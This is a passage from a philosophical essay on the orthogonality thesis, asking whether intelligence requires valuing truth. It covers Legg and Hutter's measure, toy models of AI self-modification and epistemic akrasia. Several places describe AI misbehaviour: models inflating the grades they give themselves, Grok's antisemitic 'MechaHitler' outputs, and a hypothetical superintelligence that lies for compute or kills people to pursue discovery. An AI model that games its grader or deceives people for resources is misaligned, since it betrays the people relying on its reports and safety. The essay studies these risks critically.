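All of these studies measure behaviour, and present models may not have final goals in the sense used in the thesis. If a goal is just a pattern of behaviour, as Dung assumes in the argument from reinforcement learning, then a language model has goals, and training on a few thousand examples can replace them. But if a final goal must persist across situations and direct the agent's plans, a model that acts as a careful doctor under one prompt and a reckless one under another may have none. A change in its behaviour would then be a change of role, and would be little evidence of whether an agent with a settled goal could keep that goal.

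## What changes if intelligence is defined to include a concern for truth

When Stroganov let language models rewrite their own instructions, GPT-4o accepted nearly every new version. It may have been unable to tell a better version from a merely different one, or it may have been able to tell but had no motive to check. By most definitions of intelligence, only the inability would make it less intelligent. But some people think that good thinking requires caring whether your beliefs are true. If intelligence includes that concern, it can't be fully independent of values.

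### Skill, reward and self-deception

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This definition doesn't require an agent to want the truth for its own sake. He lists scientific curiosity, along with benevolence and humility, among the values that people associate with wisdom and that a superintelligence need not share.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made a similar idea mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure how well an agent does across a very wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out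 to be biased. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is never more than 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

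Suppose there were only two environments, with unrealistically short programs of 2 and 4 bits. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other would score 0.231. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the other would score 0.181, although it earned more in total.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Using equal weights instead would reverse the ranking of the two agents above. The measure is also hard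 to turn into a practical test because a computer can only approximate its exact value, as Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent gets credit for finding things out only if doing so raises its reward. They compare an agent that soon reaches 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the explorer has a total of 36 and the other agent has about 90. The explorer doesn't catch up until round 640.

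The measure also assumes that every agent pursues the reward. An agent that ignored the reward in order to make paperclips would score badly, however good it was at making them, and so would one that ignored it in order to learn. A low score therefore doesn't show that nobody could build a capable paperclip maximiser.

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke distinguishes intelligence from rationality. In *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a discussion published by Climbing Mount Sophia, he argues that an agent needs intelligence to be rational but that intelligence is not enough. Rationality, in his view, is how an agent deals with the self-deception that inevitably comes with using general intelligence. It requires the agent to reflect on its own thinking and to care about the truth. He says AI developers are making machines that are "highly intelligent and highly irrational", because the machines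 make things up and don't care that they do.

In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Vervaeke said that what enables people to solve many kinds of problems also gives them many ways to deceive themselves. One mental shortcut he described leads people to judge a text in black on white to be truer than the same words in red and orange. People use this shortcut in every kind of problem, so it can mislead them in any of them.

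Vervaeke's account is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he accepts that a machine can be highly intelligent without caring about truth. He repeated the distinction in a later lecture, *What AI Can Never Be* (Vervaeke, 2025), which grants that large language models show forms of general intelligence but argues that they lack caring. His explanation of why a rational agent cares is also partly instrumental. He says that it wants to correct its self-deception so as not to undermine its own agency, and a paperclip maximiser would have the same reason to do so.

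### Effective intelligence

These definitions describe what an agent can do at a given time, but an agent that modifies itself may end up far more or far less capable than it was at the start. "Effective intelligence" has no standard meaning, but it can be used here for the capability an agent reaches and keeps, given how far its values lead it to track the truth.

A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates the idea. An agent considers 100 changes to itself, one after another. Half of them would raise its capability by 10%, and half would lower it by 10%. A careful agent tests every change and classifies it correctly 80% of the time, so it accepts 80% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones. Its average gain per proposal is

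0.5 × 0.8 × 10% − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% = 3%

Over 100 proposals, its expected capability grows by a factor of 1.03<sup>100</sup>, or about 19. A credulous agent starts with the same capability and could run the same tests equally well, but it wants to believe that it is improving, so it accepts 90% of proposals, whether good or bad. Its gains and losses cancel out on average, so it does no better than if it had refused every change.

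A few very lucky runs raise these averages. In a typical run, the careful agent accepts 40 good changes and 10 bad ones and grows about 16-fold. The credulous agent accepts 45 of each and loses more than a third of its capability, because a 10% gain and a 10% loss together leave it with 99% of what it had.

If the careful agent wants paperclips, and greater capability would bring it more of them, it has enough reason to run the tests without valuing truth for its own sake.

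Caring about truth doesn't guarantee improvement either. Suppose that only one proposal in ten is good. An agent that is right 80% of the time will now accept more bad changes than good ones, and its average result per proposal is

0.1 × 0.8 × 10% − 0.9 × 0.2 × 10% = −1%

After 100 proposals, the agent's expected capability has fallen to about 37% of its original level. The agent could solve this problem by running three independent tests and accepting only the changes that pass all three. It would then accept about 51% of the good changes and less than 1% of the bad ones, and its expected capability would rise by about 55% over the 100 proposals. But to know that it needs the extra tests, the agent must have a fairly accurate idea of how rare good changes are.

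### What the definition would settle

Whether a capable paperclip maximiser counts as highly intelligent depends on the definition:

| Definition of intelligence | Does the paperclip maximiser qualify? |
|---|---|
| Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning | Yes |
| Average reward across environments | Only if it pursues the rewards |
| Skill, with a concern for truth at least as a means | Yes, as long as accurate beliefs help it make paperclips |
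| Skill, with a concern for truth for its own sake | Only if it also values truth for its own sake |

If intelligence includes valuing truth for its own sake, the orthogonality thesis is false for every goal that leaves truth out. But this follows from the new definition and doesn't change what anyone can build. A machine that turned the earth into paperclips would be just as dangerous if people stopped calling it intelligent, and Bostrom's thesis could be restated with another word for its skill at planning.

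*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, which it takes to include the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. It keeps the two separate because a system can pursue a bad goal without being any less intelligent. The same reasoning applies to valuing truth for its own sake. *If Anyone Builds It* treats truth, like kindness and love, as something an agent can understand without valuing.

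Even a definition that required an agent to value truth for its own sake would exclude fewer agents than it seems to. An agent that valued a thousand accurate answers as much as one paperclip would satisfy the definition, yet it would behave almost exactly like an ordinary paperclip maximiser. To rule out such agents, the definition would have to specify how much an agent must care about truth compared with everything else, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose that amount without first deciding which agents to exclude.

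A more substantial claim would be that no machine can correct itself well without certain final goals. Vervaeke comes close to this when he suggests that genuinely self-correcting machines would have to make and maintain themselves as living things do. He doubts that artificial intelligence is possible without artificial life. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* likewise argues that knowledge and values evolved together in organisms because both serve a drive towards survival and growth. If self-correction did require such a drive, this would limit what people can build, however they defined intelligence. But organisms with that drive pursue very different things, and a paperclip maximiser has an instrumental reason to survive anyway. Supporting the claim would require evidence that an instrumental reason is not enough for self-correction.

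If intelligence requires a concern for truth only as a means, most goals about the world remain compatible with it. There are exceptions, such as agents that would use a delusion box, and whether an agent is one depends on the details of its goal and situation.

### Whether a truth-seeking AI would be safe

Neither kind of concern for truth includes concern for people. This is a problem for Elon Musk's plan to build "truth-seeking" AI at xAI, if the plan is meant to make AI safe. An obvious argument for its safety is that people are an interesting part of the universe, so an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to keep them around.

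*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they intend, and that training an AI to seek truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth. It cites xAI's model Grok, which had instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and was eventually told not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics.

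These instructions were about which claims Grok should make, so the episode is weak evidence about an AI that wanted accurate beliefs. But it shows that an instruction to make only well-supported claims may not work, let alone create a lasting desire for truth.

The other objection is that a superintelligence that valued truth above all else would kill people, because it could discover more truths by putting the resources they need to live well to other uses. This is a good reply to the argument that people are interesting. An AI could find people fascinating and still infect them to learn about disease, or keep a few under observation and build laboratories where the rest had lived. Its interest might also run out. Suppose that studying a city yielded 1,000 discoveries in the first year and that the number halved each year, while computers on the same site would yield 100 a year. From the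 fifth year on, the AI would learn more by replacing the city with computers.

The objection assumes that the AI is very powerful and values truth above everything else. An AI that cared about both truth and people's welfare might be safe, but then the protection would come from its concern for welfare.

Wanting to know the truth is also different from telling it. An AI that wanted only to learn might lie to get more computing power for its research, and an AI could be honest without being especially curious. Honesty seems more useful for safety, because people could ask an honest AI what it was planning.

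Vervaeke's proposal is broader than Musk's. According to notes on his original video essay in *an interesting video about implications* (2023), he advised developers not to try to code rules and values into the machines. In the later discussion, he said they should get machines to care as much as possible about what is true, good and beautiful, rather than try to align them with people. He hopes that even very powerful machines would become humble when they saw how little they understood of a complex reality. They might then become enlightened and help people do the same. He presents this outcome as a possibility, not a prediction, and his evidence is that enlightened people have historically extended their compassion to other beings.

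But those enlightened people were human, and presumably already had some capacity for compassion. An AI that wants to make paperclips could learn humility about its own knowledge and conclude only that it should run more tests first. Vervaeke's proposal also includes caring about the good from the start. If there are moral truths, an agent that wanted only to know them could learn them all without wanting to act on any of them.

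Present agents may not have a final concern for truth. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write that AI agents are "not at present explicitly truth-seeking", meaning they don't independently question their picture of the world or look for evidence against it. They pursue accuracy largely for instrumental reasons. For example, a model might search the web to confirm that a citation exists because its training rewarded factual answers. Marchal and colleagues also say that agents generally can't correct their own errors without outside feedback. They cite a 2023 study for this, and newer models are much better at testing ideas, but the point about motives doesn't depend on that study.

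A model that checks facts only to satisfy a grader has a less dependable instrumental concern for truth than the paperclip maximiser does. The maximiser loses paperclips whenever a relevant belief is wrong, but the model loses nothing from a mistake that the grader would miss. Marchal and colleagues suggest rewarding curiosity and verification, and penalising an agent that achieves its goal by misleading a person or another agent. The penalty would also address honesty.

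### When obeying one's own criticism backfires

An agent that cared about truth would presumably give up any conclusion it judged unjustified. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli shows that this can make the agent worse at correcting its mistakes. Agolli uses the philosophical term "epistemic akrasia" for holding a belief while judging that one's evidence doesn't justify it. It resembles weakness of will, with a belief in place of an action.

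In Agolli's main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly reasons that it contains a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then mistakenly warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't point to any error. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent still believes the flaw exists. A designer could prevent this conflict with a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

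There is a good argument for the veto. Suppose the evaluator has given such a warning in 1,000 cases, and the agent's reasoning was defective in 900 of them and sound in 100. The agent scores 1 for keeping a sound conclusion and −1 for keeping a defective one. An agent that ignores every warning scores −800, while one that always gives way scores 0. If the agent can't tell good warnings from bad ones, it should give way.

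But suppose that the agent has an internal signal, such as a measure of confidence, that usually appears when its reasoning was sound. The signal determines which conclusions the agent keeps, but its self-assessment can't use it. The self-assessment relies on a different clue, such as the result of an imperfect check. Agolli's numbers are as follows:

| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Sound conclusions | Defective conclusions |
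|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. If the agent follows its signal, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones and scores 50. The veto would change the agent's behavior only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the signal is present and the self-assessment disapproves, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. With the veto, the agent keeps only the conclusions in the top row, and its score falls to 37.

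An agent's self-assessment can therefore be highly accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where following it would make a difference. The toy model needs the same qualification. An agent that adds a new check to its existing way of choosing changes should ask how accurate the check is when the two disagree, which can't be inferred from the check's overall accuracy.

The self-assessment is still useful in Agolli's example, because it identifies conclusions that are worth checking. Suppose that the agent reports its conclusions to others, and that a thorough investigation uses up 0.2 points but reveals for certain whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13. Investigating them and reporting only the sound ones would score

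57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8

For the 39 conclusions that both the signal and the self-assessment support, investigation would use up more points than it saved.

Designers might instead train the agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that the agent could achieve this by making either of them worse. For example, an auditing agent might see two ledger entries with the same number and conclude that a company paid an invoice twice, even though numbers in that ledger aren't unique. If the agent correctly rejects this conclusion when assessing itself, training for agreement could teach it to approve the conclusion instead. Agolli cites experiments in which models were rewarded according to the grades they gave themselves. The models raised their grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate.

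A better remedy is to let the self-assessment use the internal signal, or learn from the agent's record of keeping conclusions, while it still runs its own checks. Xie's document-collecting agents had a similar independence.

Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that a current system fits his description. The closest evidence he cites comes from one model on one set of questions. A classifier that read the model's internal states scored 0.85 at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own judgements scored 0.74. This suggests that models can contain information about their errors that they don't use when they assess themselves. But the experiment tested whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning.

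If Agolli is right, an agent that cares about truth still needs to know which of its own faculties to trust. Gaining that knowledge doesn't require any particular final goal, and a paperclip maximiser would have as much reason to seek it as a scientist would.

### Predicting which agents will improve

The notion of effective intelligence is most useful for predicting which agents will improve reliably. Tests of present ability can't do this alone, since the careful and credulous agents in the toy model would get the same scores at the start. What distinguishes them is how many good and bad changes they accept. When half the proposals are good, an agent's average gain in the model is

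5% × (share of good changes accepted − share of bad changes accepted)

Before letting an agent modify itself, developers could estimate the shares of good and bad changes it accepts by including changes with known effects among its proposals. An agent that accepted 90% of each would be a poor candidate for self-modification, however well it did on other tests. The developers would also need to estimate what share of the agent's real proposals were good, since the same agent could improve with one mix of proposals and deteriorate with another.

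Developers could then investigate why an agent accepts bad changes. If it accepts just as many when it has more time and a strong incentive to be right, it probably can't recognise them. If it accepts far fewer, its motives are probably part of the problem. Developers could also compare how carefully the agent judges changes when it expects to be graded and when it expects nobody to check. An agent that cares about accuracy only because of the grader should be less careful when it expects no check, whereas one that needs accurate beliefs for a goal in the world should be equally careful in both cases.

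These measurements have to come before the self-improvement they are supposed to predict. Otherwise, people could attribute every success to a concern for truth and every failure to its absence, and the idea would explain nothing. The measurements wouldn't show whether an agent's goal was good, because a paperclip maximiser that tested its changes carefully would do very well on them.
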